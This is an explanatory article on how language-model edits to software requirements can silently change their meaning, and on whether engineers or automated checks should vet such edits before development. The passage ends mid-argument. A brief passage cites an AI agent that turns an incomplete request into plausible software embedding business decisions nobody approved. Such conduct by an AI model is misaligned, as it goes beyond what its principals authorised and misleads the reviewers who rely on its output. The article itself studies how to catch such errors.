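# Human Review of AI Edits to Software Requirements: Error Rates and Checks Before Development

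## Software requirements and the ways an AI edit can change them

A software requirement is a statement of one thing a system must do or one property it must have. Engineers usually write it as a single sentence containing the word "shall". A specification is the document that collects a system's requirements, and developers use it to design, program and test the system. Engineers now use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to edit some of this text, for example by removing a vague word, fitting a sentence to a fixed pattern or reorganizing a document. These edits can make a requirement read better but also change what it requires.

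Suppose the specification for an aircraft contains this sentence:

> When cabin pressure falls below 70 kPa, the controller shall close the outflow valve within 2 seconds unless manual mode is active.

The outflow valve lets air out of the cabin, so closing it slows the loss of pressure. The requirement has six parts: an event (pressure falling below 70 kPa), a responsible component (the controller), the verb "shall", an action, a deadline of 2 seconds, and an exception for manual mode. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, 2018), an international standard, defines a requirement as expressing a need together with its constraints and conditions. A condition is the circumstance or event under which the requirement applies, so the pressure drop and the manual-mode exception are both conditions. An edit is a meaning change if a different set of systems would satisfy the edited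 requirement. An editor can reverse the order of the clauses without changing the meaning, but deleting the last five words changes it a great deal.

Many people rely on such a sentence for different purposes. The *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023), from the professional body the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), lists coders, designers, testers, manufacturers, lawyers and regulators among its intended users. A programmer turns the sentence into code, a tester lowers the pressure in a test rig and times the valve, and a lawyer may one day ask whether the supplier delivered what the contract promised. INCOSE treats "shall" as the mark of a binding statement that somebody must verify the finished system against, so a word that looks like a stylistic choice often has contractual force.

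"Before development" means the part of a project before designers and programmers start building from an approved specification. (The standard uses "development" more broadly, to include requirements analysis.) During this time people draft, debate and review the requirements, and eventually approve a baseline, a version fixed at a given date. Correcting a sentence that may take one conversation before then can later require new code and new tests. Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues (2009), in *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, wrote from experience at the engine maker Rolls-Royce that problems in early requirements "inevitably propagate to lower levels" of the design, adding expense and delay.

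ISO/IEC/IEEE separate two checks on requirements. In requirements verification, reviewers confirm that the sentences are well formed. In requirements validation, they confirm that the sentences define the system that the stakeholders (everyone with an interest in it) intended. Most AI edits are meant to make requirements better formed, but the damage they do is a validation problem. A model can fix a requirement's clumsy wording and, in doing so, change its meaning so that it no longer describes the intended system.

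### The rules that edits try to satisfy

Standard 29148 gives nine characteristics of a good individual requirement, which Inthongsuk, Balee and colleagues (2026), in *ImReq*, tabulate as the basis for a rewriting tool. The requirement should be:

- necessary: removing it would leave a gap in the system;
- appropriate: its level of detail suits the thing it describes, and it makes no needless design decisions;
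- unambiguous: it has one possible reading;
- complete: a reader needs no further explanation;
- singular: it states one capability only;
- feasible: a team can achieve it within its technical limits, budget and schedule;
- verifiable: someone can confirm by inspection, analysis, demonstration or test that the system meets it;
- correct: it represents the stakeholder's need accurately;
- conforming: it follows the project's approved pattern and style.

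A reader can judge six of these from the wording alone, but judging correctness, feasibility and necessity requires knowledge of the project. A model given only one sentence can therefore improve it in most of these respects but cannot check whether the edit has made it incorrect.

INCOSE uses nine characteristics with the same names and adds 42 rules, many of them about individual words. Writers should avoid vague terms such as "adequate" and "sufficient", the word "not", and joining words such as "and", "or" and "unless". They should also put one thought in each sentence and give measurable targets. A tool that applies the rules strictly will flag "unless" in the cabin-pressure sentence, even though the crew's manual control depends on that word. INCOSE does not ask for such strictness. Several rules have exceptions ("not" is acceptable where a test can settle the matter), and the guide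 has an appendix on which rules apply where. The guide also describes AI tools as a possible "digital assistant" for writers who cannot keep 42 rules in mind at once.

A requirements template goes further and sets the structure of the sentence. The best-known is EARS, which Mavin and colleagues developed while extracting engine-control requirements from an airworthiness regulation. It has five patterns. A requirement that always applies has no opening clause, as in "The control system shall prevent engine overspeed." A requirement that responds to an event opens with "When", one that applies throughout a state opens with "While", and one that concerns an optional feature opens with "Where". A requirement that deals with unwanted behaviour uses "If" and "then". Writers can combine the keywords, and the clauses follow the order of events. Preconditions come before the trigger because they have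 to hold before it can have any effect, and the response comes last because it is required only if the preconditions hold and the trigger occurs.

The choice of keyword affects what the controller must do. "When cabin pressure falls below 70 kPa" requires it to act once, at the moment the pressure drops below that level. "While cabin pressure is below 70 kPa" requires it to keep the valve shut for as long as the pressure stays there. The two versions also differ if somebody switches the controller on when the pressure is already low. The "when" version then arguably requires no action, because the pressure has not fallen below 70 kPa since the controller was switched on.

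MASTeR, a template common in the car industry, forces a similar choice. It consists of a main pattern for what the system does and an optional condition pattern, which opens with "As soon as the event", "If" or "As long as". The main pattern for functions accepts "shall", "should" or "will" as the verb, according to the model instructions in *On Converting Natural Language Requirements into Semi-Formal Templates Using LLMs* (Roßkothen, Fuchß and colleagues, 2026). So if an edit changes "shall" to "should", the sentence still fits the template. Conformity to a template is therefore useful evidence that a sentence is well formed, but very weak evidence that it has kept its meaning.

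### From one sentence to a whole document

The smallest edit repairs a single requirement. An engineer or a tool finds a defect, such as a pronoun with two possible referents, and the model rewrites the sentence to fix it. The rest of the sentence should stay the same.

Converting a requirement to a template is harder than it sounds because old text seldom fits the slots neatly. One clause in the regulation that the Rolls-Royce team worked on requires a demonstration that the engine stays within its limits when a fault makes the engine controller switch from one mode, channel or system to another. The team's EARS version requires the engine to stay within limits "When the Engine Control System changes operational mode". Read literally, that covers every change of mode, with or without a fault, and omits the demonstration. The new sentence may well be what the regulator intended for the controller,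 since the team included the company's certification expert and consulted advisory material and other specialists. But nobody could establish that from the two sentences alone, and a model is often given nothing more.

Conversion often involves splitting requirements, since both templates and rules call for one demand per sentence. Roßkothen and colleagues used a set of 249 requirements from five projects that students and researchers had earlier rewritten by hand in MASTeR form, producing 410 requirements. Of the originals, 168 stayed whole and 81 became two or more, in one case eleven. The team worked with a supplier of automotive software whose customers' projects typically hold thousands of requirements, and they consider manual conversion nearly infeasible at that scale. This makes it attractive to use a model that converts each requirement separately and many at the same time.

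A model can also restructure a whole document, for instance by sorting a loose specification into the standard sections for functions, interfaces and performance. It then moves, merges and renumbers sentences as well as rewriting them. The last kind of edit applies one change throughout a document, and it is the only kind that is meant to change the meaning. If the customer raises the pressure threshold from 70 to 75 kPa, the old number appears in the valve requirement and perhaps also in a requirement for a warning light and a table of alarm limits. The model can change too little, so that the warning light still comes on at 70 kPa, or too much, so that an unrelated 70 kPa elsewhere becomes 75.

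### How a fluent edit changes the demand

Some edits are harmless. This one moves the exception to the front and rewords the deadline: "Unless manual mode is active, when cabin pressure falls below 70 kPa, the controller shall close the outflow valve no more than 2 seconds later." Any controller that satisfies one version satisfies the other. The four edits below are just as fluent, and a quick reader might approve any of them.

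| Edited sentence | What happened | What a developer would build |
|---|---|---|
| When cabin pressure stays below 70 kPa for 2 seconds, the controller shall close the outflow valve unless manual mode is active. | The deadline became a waiting time. | A controller that waits 2 seconds before it acts, with a valve that closes at any speed |
| When cabin pressure falls below 70 kPa, the controller should close the outflow valve within 2 seconds unless manual mode is active. | "Shall" weakened to "should". | A controller that closes the valve if time and budget allow; if the function is missing, the tester has no failure to report |
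| When cabin pressure falls below 70 kPa, the controller shall close the outflow valve within 2 seconds. | The exception disappeared. | A controller that shuts the valve even after the crew has taken manual control |
| When cabin pressure falls below 70 kPa for more than 500 milliseconds, the controller shall close the outflow valve within 2 seconds unless manual mode is active. | The model added a condition. | A controller with a filter that ignores short dips and reacts half a second later to long ones |

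The edited sentence about waiting keeps both original numbers and their units but changes what the "2 seconds" refers to. Edits can also introduce simpler errors, such as a wrong digit or unit. *IDRAAK* (Ahir, 2026), which sorts shifts of meaning into fifteen categories, gives an example in which milliseconds become microseconds and "shall" becomes "should". Numbers can also go wrong when no model does the editing. In INCOSE's guide, a "before" sentence says that a pumping station must maintain a flow of 100 litres per second for 30 minutes. The "improved" sentence specifies 100 ±10 litres for a minimum of 30 minutes. The example is meant to show the added tolerance, but the new sentence omits "per second" and so no longer gives a flow rate. This error appears in an edition for which the guide lists twelve reviewers.

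Negation is fragile for a different reason, which is that the rules encourage editors to remove it. An editor who wants neither "unless" nor "not" in the cabin sentence has to state the exception positively. "If automatic mode is active" keeps the meaning only if the controller has exactly two modes. If there is also a standby mode, the original requires the valve to close in standby and the rewrite does not. A one-word slip, "if manual mode is active", reverses the requirement, so the controller acts only when the crew has taken over. Experts following the rule also knowingly change requirements. INCOSE replaces a ban on mercury in a product with a limit on people's exposure to it of at most 0.025 milligrams per cubic metre over eight hours. The reasons are sensible, since nobody can measure an amount of exactly zero, and toxicity may be the customer's real concern. But a product with a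 well-sealed mercury switch fails the old requirement and could pass the new one. The customer should decide whether to accept that change, which looks like an improvement in wording.

One way an edit can lose a condition is by deleting it. INCOSE advises removing escape clauses, phrases such as "where possible" that give a developer an excuse to do nothing, and one example in its guide removes "where there is sufficient space". An editor has to distinguish these from conditions such as "unless manual mode is active", which appears in the same place in a sentence but is specific, testable and intentional. Two requirements from the EARS paper show how dangerous losing a condition can be. When the aircraft is on the ground, a command for reverse thrust must enable the thrust reverser; in flight, the same command must leave it inhibited. Without its opening clause, the ground requirement would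 let the reverser deploy in the air, which Mavin and colleagues call "potentially catastrophic".

An edit can also lose a condition that was never in the sentence, which is less obvious. According to *Requirements Formalization*, which describes how engineers translate requirements into formal logic, people often read a requirement in a section about one operating mode as applying only in that mode, and the formal version loses this context unless someone adds it as a precondition. Moving a requirement to another section must have the same effect. If the cabin sentence stood under the heading "Cruise" and a model moves it to "Valve control", its wording stays the same, but the developer now builds a controller that closes the valve in every phase of flight. The summary sheet, INCOSE's *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), includes a one-line rule to prevent this, under which writers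 should state where a condition applies and not leave readers to infer it. Old specifications need editing most and are the least likely to have followed this rule.

Some edits are hard to judge as correct or incorrect because the original had two readings. Suppose the pressure drops to 60 kPa in manual mode and the crew then returns to automatic. The original sentence doesn't specify whether the valve must then close. A rewrite in the style of a logical formula, "when pressure is below 70 kPa AND manual mode is inactive", requires it to close. This edit removes an ambiguity, as the rules require, but it also makes a design decision.

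### Why "verifiable" invites an invented value

The half-second filter in the table is invented content, meaning a value, condition or function that the edit adds and no source supports. The filter could be a good idea, since sensors do produce brief false readings, but nobody asked for it. Of the listed characteristics, verifiability encourages this kind of error the most.

If the cabin requirement had said "close the outflow valve quickly", it would not be verifiable, because a tester could not decide whether a valve passes. INCOSE advises writers to replace such words with specific quantities. The right quantity has to come from the customer or from an analysis of how fast a cabin loses air. An engineer can ask for it. A model that has only the sentence and an instruction to make it verifiable can leave the vague word in place and fail the instruction, insert a visible gap for someone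 to fill, or write a plausible number. "Within 2 seconds" and "within 5 seconds" would both satisfy every rule about wording, but the developer would choose a different motor for the valve in each case.

The sources from which an editing tool takes its rules contain many examples of vague wording replaced with a specific figure. In INCOSE's guide, a system that "shall use minimum power" becomes one that draws no more than 50 watts, and a display of "relevant aircraft" becomes a display of aircraft within 20 kilometres of the airfield. Another example is more careful, changing "usually be online" to an availability above "xx%" and leaving the figure blank. The guide also notes that it is up to the customer to decide which aircraft are relevant. The 50 watts and 20 kilometres are harmless as illustrations in a handbook, but they would be binding in a specification.

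A reasonable-looking number can be far off. In one of INCOSE's examples, a first draft about arsenic in drinking water refers to "allowable levels". Replacing that phrase with a limit of 1 part per trillion would make the sentence precise, but the US regulator's actual limit is 10 parts per billion, ten thousand times higher. INCOSE warns that the stricter limit may be impossible to measure with current technology, or very expensive to check. A supplier who accepted the invented limit would price the job to meet it or refuse the job.

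Roßkothen and colleagues built a precaution against this into their conversion system. One model rewrites the requirement, a second scores the result on the nine characteristics and comments on its faults, and the first then tries again. The system withholds comments that call for a specific value, to avoid pushing the rewriting model to "hallucinate a specific value". The requirement then stays vague, which is better than an invented value provided someone notices the vagueness and asks the customer before development starts.

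### Errors that no single sentence shows

In the cases so far, a careful reader could find the error by comparing the old and new sentences, but this is harder when the edit splits a requirement in two. Suppose the cabin requirement says that the controller shall close the outflow valve *and alert the crew* within 2 seconds unless manual mode is active. The editor has to decide whether the deadline and the exception apply to both actions. If the exception applies to both, the developer builds a system that does not warn of falling pressure while a pilot is controlling the valve by hand, which is probably when the pilot most needs the warning. If it applies only to the valve, the system gives the alert in either mode. The grammar allows both readings, so the editor has to understand what the system does to choose correctly. In an INCOSE example, a subsystem must display the names of items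 and record their locations "without obscuring the User_ID". The correct split repeats the opening condition in both halves but attaches that phrase only to the display, because recording a location cannot obscure anything.

Omission, where the edit drops a requirement, condition or value, is simpler and can be worse. When a model restructures a long document and leaves out one requirement, every remaining sentence may be correct, so a reader can detect the omission only by checking the original. If the cabin requirement is dropped, the developer builds a controller without automatic closure, and the testers do not look for it because they take their tests from the same specification.

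An edit can break the links between documents even if it leaves every sentence intact. Engineers keep track of where each requirement came from and what depends on it, a practice called traceability. ISO/IEC/IEEE describe it as a path that leads up to the parent requirement or need, and down to child requirements and eventually the implementation. Projects often record these paths in a matrix that lists requirements by number. Suppose the cabin requirement is number 112, and a model splits it in two, giving the alert the new number 113. The safety analysis behind the alert is still linked to 112, and so is the test. The developer builds the alert because it is in the specification. But the test for 112 now covers only the valve, and an engineer who later looks up 113 finds no reason for it and no test that would fail if it were removed.

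## The case for an engineer approving every edit

The most cautious way to use a model for editing is to treat everything it produces as a suggestion. An engineer compares each proposed sentence with the original and must accept it before it enters the specification. This applies to even the smallest edits, because changing one word can reverse a requirement.

The main reason for having an engineer approve every edit is that only people know what the customer intended. A specification records part of it, and the rest is in old emails and the memories of engineers who attended the meetings. For instance, the cabin-pressure requirement doesn't specify whether the valve must close when the crew returns to automatic mode with the pressure already low. An engineer may know, and one who doesn't can phone the customer. Markus Eisele, a Java specialist who writes about AI coding tools, argues in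 O'Reilly's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* that even a team that skips detailed specifications needs somebody to decide whether the result matches the real goal. That person "becomes the oracle", the testers' term for whatever supplies the right answer.

Somebody also has to answer for the document. If a customer and supplier have a dispute over a valve that stayed open, a lawyer will want to know who approved the wording. Unlike a model, an engineer who approved it can explain the choice and bear the consequences. Mandl and Mandl (2026) argue similarly in *AI-driven Software Development*, a framework for companies handing more of their work to AI. They expect AI agents to prepare larger parts of a project, but say people must still set the goals, judge the result using their knowledge of the field, and approve it. They consider human approval a prerequisite for using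 agents in real projects, along with logs and limits on what the agents can access.

The approver is also the last person certain to see both the original requirement and the edited one. Developers and testers work from the approved baseline, where an invented half-second filter looks as deliberate as the other requirements. A vague requirement would at least prompt them to ask a question. Eisele's *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy* (August 2026) describes how an agent can turn an incomplete request into software that compiles, passes the available tests and looks consistent, although nobody approved the business decisions it contains. Eisele writes that this "coherent appearance is part of the risk now."

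Plausible values could go unnoticed in specifications long before language models existed. *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime* (Langenfeld, Post and Podelski, 2016) examines a Bosch project to develop a voltage converter for hybrid cars. Engineers sometimes entered a plausible value so they could run a test before the hardware data arrived, then forgot to replace it. Seven such values stayed in the requirements until a review found them.

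### How ImReq leaves the decision to the user

ImReq, the rewriting tool that Inthongsuk and colleagues presented in November 2026, is a working design for this kind of approval. The user uploads a table of requirements and any project documents, then chooses EARS or the sentence conventions of standard 29148 as the target form.

For each requirement, ImReq then sends nine separate requests to a language model, one for each characteristic in the standard. Each request contains the rule for its characteristic and a fixed pass/fail condition, which keeps the prompt short and the answer on one subject. The user gets a verdict for each characteristic and a written reason for each failure. Only the requests about correctness, feasibility and necessity include excerpts from the uploaded documents. If the user has uploaded none, ImReq marks all three as undetermined, which is sensible because a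 guess about correctness would look just like a finding.

Inthongsuk and colleagues demonstrate the assessment on "Ability for the user to send, receive, and delete e-mail and attachments", which scores one out of nine. It has no subject, is a fragment where the standard calls for a "shall" sentence, gives a tester nothing to observe, and by their count combines six capabilities (three actions on two kinds of object). It passes only the test for being unambiguous, yet "delete attachments" could mean removing a file from a message that stays in the mailbox, or only deleting the file along with the message. If the model splits the sentence into six requirements, the developer may have to build the first kind of deletion, which the customer may never have wanted. Inthongsuk and colleagues say that the tool splits requirements too readily and plan to correct this.

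The assessment prompts also forbid the model to introduce numbers or conditions that the original requirement does not contain. This ban is broader than Roßkothen and colleagues' precaution, which covered invented values but not invented conditions. It is still only an instruction, and a model can fail to follow it. It is also hard to reconcile with the next step, in which the model rewrites every requirement that failed on any characteristic. The rewrite can supply a missing subject, add "shall" or split a compound sentence. Where a requirement was not verifiable, the model adds "an observable acceptance condition", which it may have to invent. Inthongsuk and colleagues describe the ban as part of the assessment and do not mention it for the rewriting, so users have the most reason to check the requirements that failed on verifiability.

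ImReq next computes two similarity scores for each pair of sentences. Token similarity is the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words the sentences share divided by the number that appear in either. The cabin-pressure requirement has 21 distinct words, counting numbers. Replacing "unless" with "if" leaves 20 shared words out of 22, a score of 0.91. The harmless edit that moves the exception to the front and changes the deadline to "no more than 2 seconds later" leaves 20 out of 25, a score of 0.80. The edit that reverses the exception therefore scores higher than the one that keeps the meaning.

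The other score, meaning similarity, compares sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that sentences with similar content get similar lists. Inthongsuk and colleagues acknowledge that a high score on either measure cannot rule out an inserted negation or a changed number. ImReq uses the scores to flag rewrites that have drifted from the original, never to accept an edit.

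Finally, the user sees each original requirement beside the suggested rewrite, with the differences highlighted, and chooses which to keep. This helps catch some of the errors that are hardest to find in a finished document. If a rewrite drops "unless manual mode is active", the change is highlighted, whereas someone reading only the new text would see no sign of it. A whole requirement is also unlikely to disappear unnoticed, because ImReq rewrites requirements one at a time. However, the comparison covers only the sentences, so when a requirement is split, someone still has to update the links to tests and safety analyses.

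### What the approval of ten practitioners shows

Inthongsuk and colleagues tried ImReq with ten practitioners, mostly from small and medium-sized companies in Thailand. Eight had more than five years' experience in software development. None used a formal checklist, standard or tool to review requirements, and five spent more than five hours per project on reviews.

In the first part of the study, each participant ranked three versions of the same ten requirements without knowing which was which. One version was the original, and the other two came from ImReq, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Of the 100 rankings, 74 put the GPT-5.4 version first, 25 the Gemini version and one the original. The mean rank of the GPT-5.4 version was 2.62, where 3 is best, so if nobody gave ties, participants placed it last, below the original, in 12 rankings.

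This is good evidence that practitioners like the rewritten sentences, but it provides little evidence about whether the sentences still mean the same thing. The ten requirements came from PURE, a public collection of requirements documents, so the participants had presumably never worked on the projects and could not have known what the customers wanted. They would probably prefer a version with a clear deadline to a vague original even if the deadline was wrong. Preferences also seem to vary with the judges and the sample. When three members of the research team compared the same two models blind on 50 requirements from PURE, they split almost evenly, preferring GPT-5.4 in 76 of 150 judgments and Gemini in 74.

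The participants then used ImReq on 10 to 15 of their own requirements and rated the suggestions. They gave it 4.2 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning, 4.2 for saving time and 3.7 for usability in a real project. The rating for meaning is stronger evidence than the blind ranking, since the participants knew what their own requirements were for, but it is still an opinion, and nobody counted the meaning changes. A participant who overlooked a lost exception would have rated that rewrite as faithful, so a tool that preserves meaning and one that changes it in ways that are hard to notice could get the same score. To tell them apart, researchers would have to know which edits were wrong and count how many the participants rejected.

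Having an engineer approve every edit helps only if the engineer notices the errors. People often accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. An engineer who has accepted 200 good suggestions in a row may not read the next one carefully.

### Whether later tests would catch the error

One argument against requiring approval at this stage is that testing comes later. On this view, if the model changes a requirement by mistake, the developer will build the wrong thing, a test will fail and somebody will correct the requirement.

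An example in Eisele's *Spec-Driven Development* (October 2026) shows how automated checks can miss a mismatch between code and specification. Eisele had been working on a shopping-cart policy with Bob, IBM's AI coding assistant. The design changed from 30 days to 90 days, but the code stayed at 30. All the old tests still passed because their assertions, the lines that state what result a test expects, did not include the new figure. Every requirement number was also still linked as before. Tests compare the program with the expectations written into them, not with the specification, so every test can pass and every link can stay intact even when the program does not meet the specification.

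In Eisele's example the specification changed and the software did not. Suppose instead that a model had accidentally changed 30 to 90 while tidying the document, and a developer had then updated the code to match. The old test, written for 30, would fail, and someone would ask where the 90 came from. Tests written before the edit therefore give some protection once the code changes. A new project has no such tests. Its testers and developers both work from the edited specification, so the tests and the code both use 90. The same thing happens when one AI agent writes the requirements, the program and the tests. For changes that involve security, money or regulated data, Eisele therefore recommends that the agent proposing the implementation not be the only source of its requirements and tests.

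The Bosch project provides some evidence for the other side. Of 588 known defects in its system requirements, reviewers found 509 during requirements reviews, and the other 79 were found later. Langenfeld and colleagues could establish when 76 of those 79 were detected, and just over half of the 76 were found in system tests and vehicle tests. Tests on real hardware do reveal some wrong requirements, because a converter that does the wrong thing may visibly misbehave, although a filter that delays the cabin valve by half a second might not. These figures exclude defects that neither the reviewers nor the testers found.

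The same records also give a reason not to rely too heavily on approval. The reviewers found all 85 wording defects that the project recorded, but they missed 7 of the 22 errors in calculations and comparisons. All seven were a wrong sign or a wrong comparison symbol, such as "<" for ">". An AI edit could easily introduce such an error. ImReq's highlighting might help because it would mark the changed symbol, whereas a reviewer reading an ordinary specification has to notice the error without seeing a correct version next to it.

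### What a late fix costs

Approving every edit takes many hours, and the usual justification is that errors become far more expensive to fix later. The first item in Barry Boehm and Victor Basili's *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001) is that finding and fixing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive" than doing so during requirements and design. They added "often" to an older version of the claim because the ratio was closer to 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. They also wrote that good architecture could reduce the ratio considerably in large critical systems by confining most fixes to small parts of the program.

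Estimates for spacecraft and military aircraft are higher still. *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, a NASA study by Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004), sets the cost of fixing a requirements error at 1 unit if the team finds it while writing requirements. The cost rises to between 3 and 8 units during design, between 21 and 78 during integration and testing, and between 29 and more than 1,500 once the system is in operation. The study based its estimates partly on a hypothetical project, and the wide range for systems in operation suggests that the cost depends heavily on the individual case.

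Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, doubted that the pattern was general. They traced the claim through the literature and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's 1981 textbook or to works related to it. The NASA study tabulates nine earlier sources for its cost factors. According to Menzies and colleagues, only Boehm's book among these used real project data, and several of the others were invented examples. Practitioners in a small survey still agreed more with the statement that requirements errors cost most to fix in production and least in early development than with any of the ten other software "laws" on the list.

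Menzies and colleagues then examined records from 171 projects between 2006 and 2014. Developers had logged their working time in minutes and the phases in which each defect arose and was removed. The researchers divided the time spent in each removal activity by the number of defects it removed. For defects in requirements, the median was 13 minutes at a requirements review, 10 minutes at unit test (a test of one small part of the program), 33 minutes at integration test and 24 minutes at system test. These figures were statistically indistinguishable because times varied so much within each phase. The only increase that stood out in the data set was for defects from the planning phase, which took three times as long to remove at unit test as at requirements review.

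This is strong evidence against a universal factor of 100, but it is less relevant to an aircraft valve. The typical project lasted two months and had a team of six. The data exclude repairs after delivery and do not distinguish trivial defects from severe ones. Menzies and colleagues write that delay may still make defects harder to fix in high-assurance software and in systems with complex architectures. All 171 teams also followed the Team Software Process, in which developers check their own work against a list and colleagues then inspect it. These teams removed 44% of their defects before they wrote any code. The study therefore shows that late fixes took little effort for teams that reviewed carefully, but not what would happen if those teams stopped reviewing.

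The Bosch figures fall between the extremes. Fixing a requirements defect took 3 to 5 hours on average if the team found it in an early phase, about 20 hours at system test and 23 at vehicle test. Part of this increase is probably due to the kind of defect that survives until testing rather than to the delay. The defect that took longest to fix, at 86 hours, involved a conflict among 16 requirements in different documents, which is also why the reviewers had missed it. The seven wrong signs and comparison symbols took 8 hours each on average.

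A factor of about five therefore seems a safer assumption than 100 for a project like Bosch's, and for small business software the penalty may be negligible. Whether a factor of five justifies an engineer's time depends on how many edits are wrong and how many of those the engineer notices. Repair hours also exclude the harm an error does before anyone fixes it. Menzies and colleagues mention the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999 because one program supplied figures in imperial units and another expected metric ones. An edit as small as changing one unit could cause the same kind of mismatch.

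### How safety standards treat a tool that can introduce errors

Engineers in regulated industries had to decide how far to trust their tools long before language models existed. Civil aviation uses DO-178C, a standard for airborne software, and DO-330, a companion document on tools. The European aviation regulator EASA's guidance, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, refers applicants to section 12.2 of DO-178C for tool qualification. Qualifying a tool means producing evidence, to a set level of rigour, that it does its job reliably.

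A project does not have to qualify every tool. *DO-330 Introduction*, from AFuzion, a consultancy in the field, bases the decision on whether the tool can insert an error into the software or fail to detect one, whether its output will go unverified by the other checks that DO-178C prescribes, and whether the project relies on that output to meet the standard's objectives. A model that rewrites requirements can insert an error, and the project relies on the result. But if people check every rewritten requirement independently of the model, the project does not need to qualify it.

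The alternative, qualifying the tool itself, is demanding. According to Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, a tool that could insert an error into software of the most critical class needs qualification at level 1, the strictest of five, while one that could only fail to detect an error needs level 4 or 5. A general-purpose language model seems unlikely to reach level 1, because the same prompt can produce different answers on different days and the provider may replace the model. Inthongsuk and colleagues ran each of their requirements through the models once and say they did not measure how much the output varies between runs. For an aircraft maker, having people verify every edit may well be the only practical way to use such a model.

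ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, leads to a similar conclusion. Engineers first judge whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. If it could, they judge how confident they are that their process would prevent or detect the error. If their confidence is high, the tool gets the lowest of three tool confidence levels and needs no qualification.

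Both standards support approving every edit, but the exemption depends on checking that works. Clicking "accept" 300 times in an afternoon does not verify 300 requirements. Under ISO 26262, a team whose reviewers miss a large share of wrong edits would have no grounds for high confidence. The standards also allow software to do some of the checking. A program that compares old and new sentences cannot insert an error, so if it replaced human review, it would need qualification at a much less demanding level than the editing model.

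### How much approval its advocates want

*Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues, August 2026) gives teams a reason to keep approving edits even when their model has done well on other requirements work. The study evaluated models on five tasks, including sorting requirements into types, writing specifications from user feedback and finding links between project documents. Performance ranged from moderate to high depending on the task, and no model was consistently the best, so a good record at one task is a poor guide to another. The study supports the case only indirectly, because none of the five tasks was to edit an existing requirement. For writing specifications, it tested five small open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, which are much weaker than the models engineers now use. The two large models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1, were tested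 only on finding and explaining links.

Some people who argue for human approval would not require it everywhere. Mandl and Mandl let each company decide where a human decision is necessary, and they acknowledge that review takes time. They cite a trial by the research organisation METR in which experienced programmers, working on code they knew well, took longer with AI than without it, partly because they had to review and correct its suggestions. Eisele reports a similar problem in teams that had agents write detailed plans for people to approve. Some plans reached 1,000 lines, and the code could still depart from them. Eisele thinks that letting an agent write the first version of a specification makes everything look controlled while adding to what people have to read.

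Eisele recommends matching the approval to the risk. A change to a payment system needs explicit approval and independent evidence, and a copyedit should not require the same process. This is sensible when the size of a change is known beforehand, but a dangerous edit to a requirement usually starts as a copyedit. For example, a model asked to shorten a sentence may remove the exception for manual mode. A person or a program therefore has to compare the two sentences before deciding how much approval the edit needs.

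## The case for automated checks that send doubtful edits to people

If a program can compare each edited requirement with its original, people need to read only the edits that the program cannot clear. Supporters of this approach accept that an engineer or the customer must decide what a requirement was meant to specify, but they object to making these people read hundreds of edits that didn't change the meaning.

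The case for automated checks rests mainly on the size of projects. The automotive supplier that worked with Roßkothen and colleagues has customers whose projects contain thousands of requirements. If a model edits 3,000 of them and an engineer needs six minutes to compare each original with its edited version, the review takes 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks. The engineer spends most of that time confirming that harmless edits are harmless, and is likely to start reading less carefully long before the end.

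A program checks the last pair of sentences exactly as it checks the first, and it is better than people at catching some errors. For example, a program that compares two sentences character by character cannot overlook a changed comparison symbol, the kind of error that Bosch's reviewers missed.

A team can also use the hours it saves to review the doubtful edits more thoroughly, for instance by having two engineers read each one. So the more ambitious supporters can claim that automated checks would leave fewer errors in a specification than having someone read everything once.

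### What a program can compare without understanding the sentence

A short script can list the numbers, units, negations and binding verbs in both sentences and report any difference. Of the four faulty edits to the cabin-pressure requirement, it would catch the "shall" that became "should", the missing "unless" and the added 500 milliseconds. It would miss the edit that turned the 2-second deadline into a waiting time, because that sentence keeps both numbers and the exception. It might also flag the harmless edit that changed "within 2 seconds" to "no more than 2 seconds later", because it could count "no" as a negation.

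Whole requirements that disappear from a restructured document are easier to find, provided each has a number. The program compares the numbers before and after the edit and lists any that are missing. This takes seconds even for a very long document, but it misses a requirement that keeps its number and loses a condition.

To tell whether an edit moved a clause or changed it, a program needs some representation of what the sentence requires. Formal logic provides an exact comparison of the original and edited sentences, while a similarity score or another language model's verdict can provide a rough one, whose accuracy researchers have measured.

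### Comparing two requirements in logic

The first step is to name the facts that the requirement is about. The cabin-pressure requirement needs three: the pressure falls below 70 kPa, manual mode is active, and the valve closes within 2 seconds. The original sentence then becomes a formula:

> (pressure falls AND NOT manual mode) → valve closes in time

The arrow means "if ... then". Such a formula is false in only one situation, when everything on the left is true and the right side is false. In manual mode the left side is false, so the controller satisfies the requirement whatever the valve does. The edit that lost the exception gives a shorter formula:

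> pressure falls → valve closes in time

The next step uses a solver, a program that either finds values that make a set of formulas true or proves that none exist. It searches for a case that satisfies the original formula and violates the edited one, then for the reverse. If neither case exists, the two formulas are equivalent; otherwise, the solver returns a case where they differ.

| Edit | Case that satisfies only the original | Case that satisfies only the edit |
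|---|---|---|
| The exception moves to the front | None | None |
| The exception disappears | Pressure falls in manual mode and the valve stays open | None |
| "Unless" becomes "if" | Pressure falls in manual mode and the valve stays open | Pressure falls outside manual mode and the valve stays open |
| The threshold rises to 75 kPa | Pressure falls to 72 kPa outside manual mode and the valve stays open | None |

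The solver has to search in both directions because losing the exception makes the requirement stricter, and a program that checked only whether the new version still guarantees everything in the old one would miss the change. The result also covers every possible combination of values, which no set of test cases can do. But "shall" and "should" would normally produce the same formula, because the arrow has no weaker form, so a team still needs the simple script.

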